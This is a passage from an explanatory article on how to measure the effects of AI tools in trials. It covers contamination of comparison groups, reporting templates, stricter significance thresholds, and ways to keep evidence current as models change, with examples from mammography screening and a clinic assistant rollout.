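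The comparison group may also use AI without permission, which the guidelines call contamination. Researchers should record actual use, randomise whole teams where people share work, and base the main result on the groups as assigned. Suppose the assistant cuts repeat contacts by 4 points, but a quarter of the comparison clinics get the same benefit from a free chatbot. The measured difference will be 3 points. This understates the benefit of AI over no AI, but it is the right figure for a buyer whose clerks would otherwise use the free chatbot.

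The guidelines also offer a template for claims, which includes the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect and its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. For the staged release, the service might report that access to the assistant cut repeat contacts in its clinics by 2 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8) over three months, compared with clerks writing replies without it. Anyone who wants to apply this result to hospitals or a later model needs further evidence.

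For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. This reduces false positives, but a trial then needs about 70% more participants to keep 80% power. Nobody has yet measured whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The main objection to these designs is that they take too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. Even according to the guidelines, AI systems change faster than traditional trials can follow, and the larger samples required by the guidelines make trials take even longer.

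One approach is to study mechanisms, the steps through which a tool produces its effect. The guidelines recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to do this. In PRAIM, the software would have raised an alert on 3,959 scans in the AI group. Radiologists had already marked many of these as suspicious, so they saw only 2,233 alerts, and they accepted 1,077. If a new version raises better alerts, an analyst can forecast its effect by revising the estimates for that step and keeping the others. The forecast will be wrong if radiologists also start to trust the alerts more, so this method works best for small changes to the software.

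When a system is updated, researchers can also repeat part of a study by running the new version on past cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system, apparently the one MASAI used, on past scans from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so under MASAI's rules two radiologists would read more of these scans. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital can compare versions this way without waiting years for new cancers, but it cannot learn from old scans how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

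A permanent comparison group deals with the objection most directly. When the supplier of the AI assistant releases a new version, the health service can give it to a random half of the 360 clinics and keep the other half on the old one. After three months, the service could reliably detect a difference between the versions of about 1.2 points in repeat contacts. It would continue to measure what the assistant adds by comparing these clinics with the 40 in the holdback, which work without it.

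The holdback becomes harder to justify once the benefit is clear, because patients of those 40 clinics go without it. The service could share the burden by holding back a different group of clinics each year. But if clerks in the new group had lost skills while using the assistant, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have, the comparison would overstate what the assistant adds. Keeping the original 40 clinics avoids that problem, as long as their clerks do not start using chatbots of their own.
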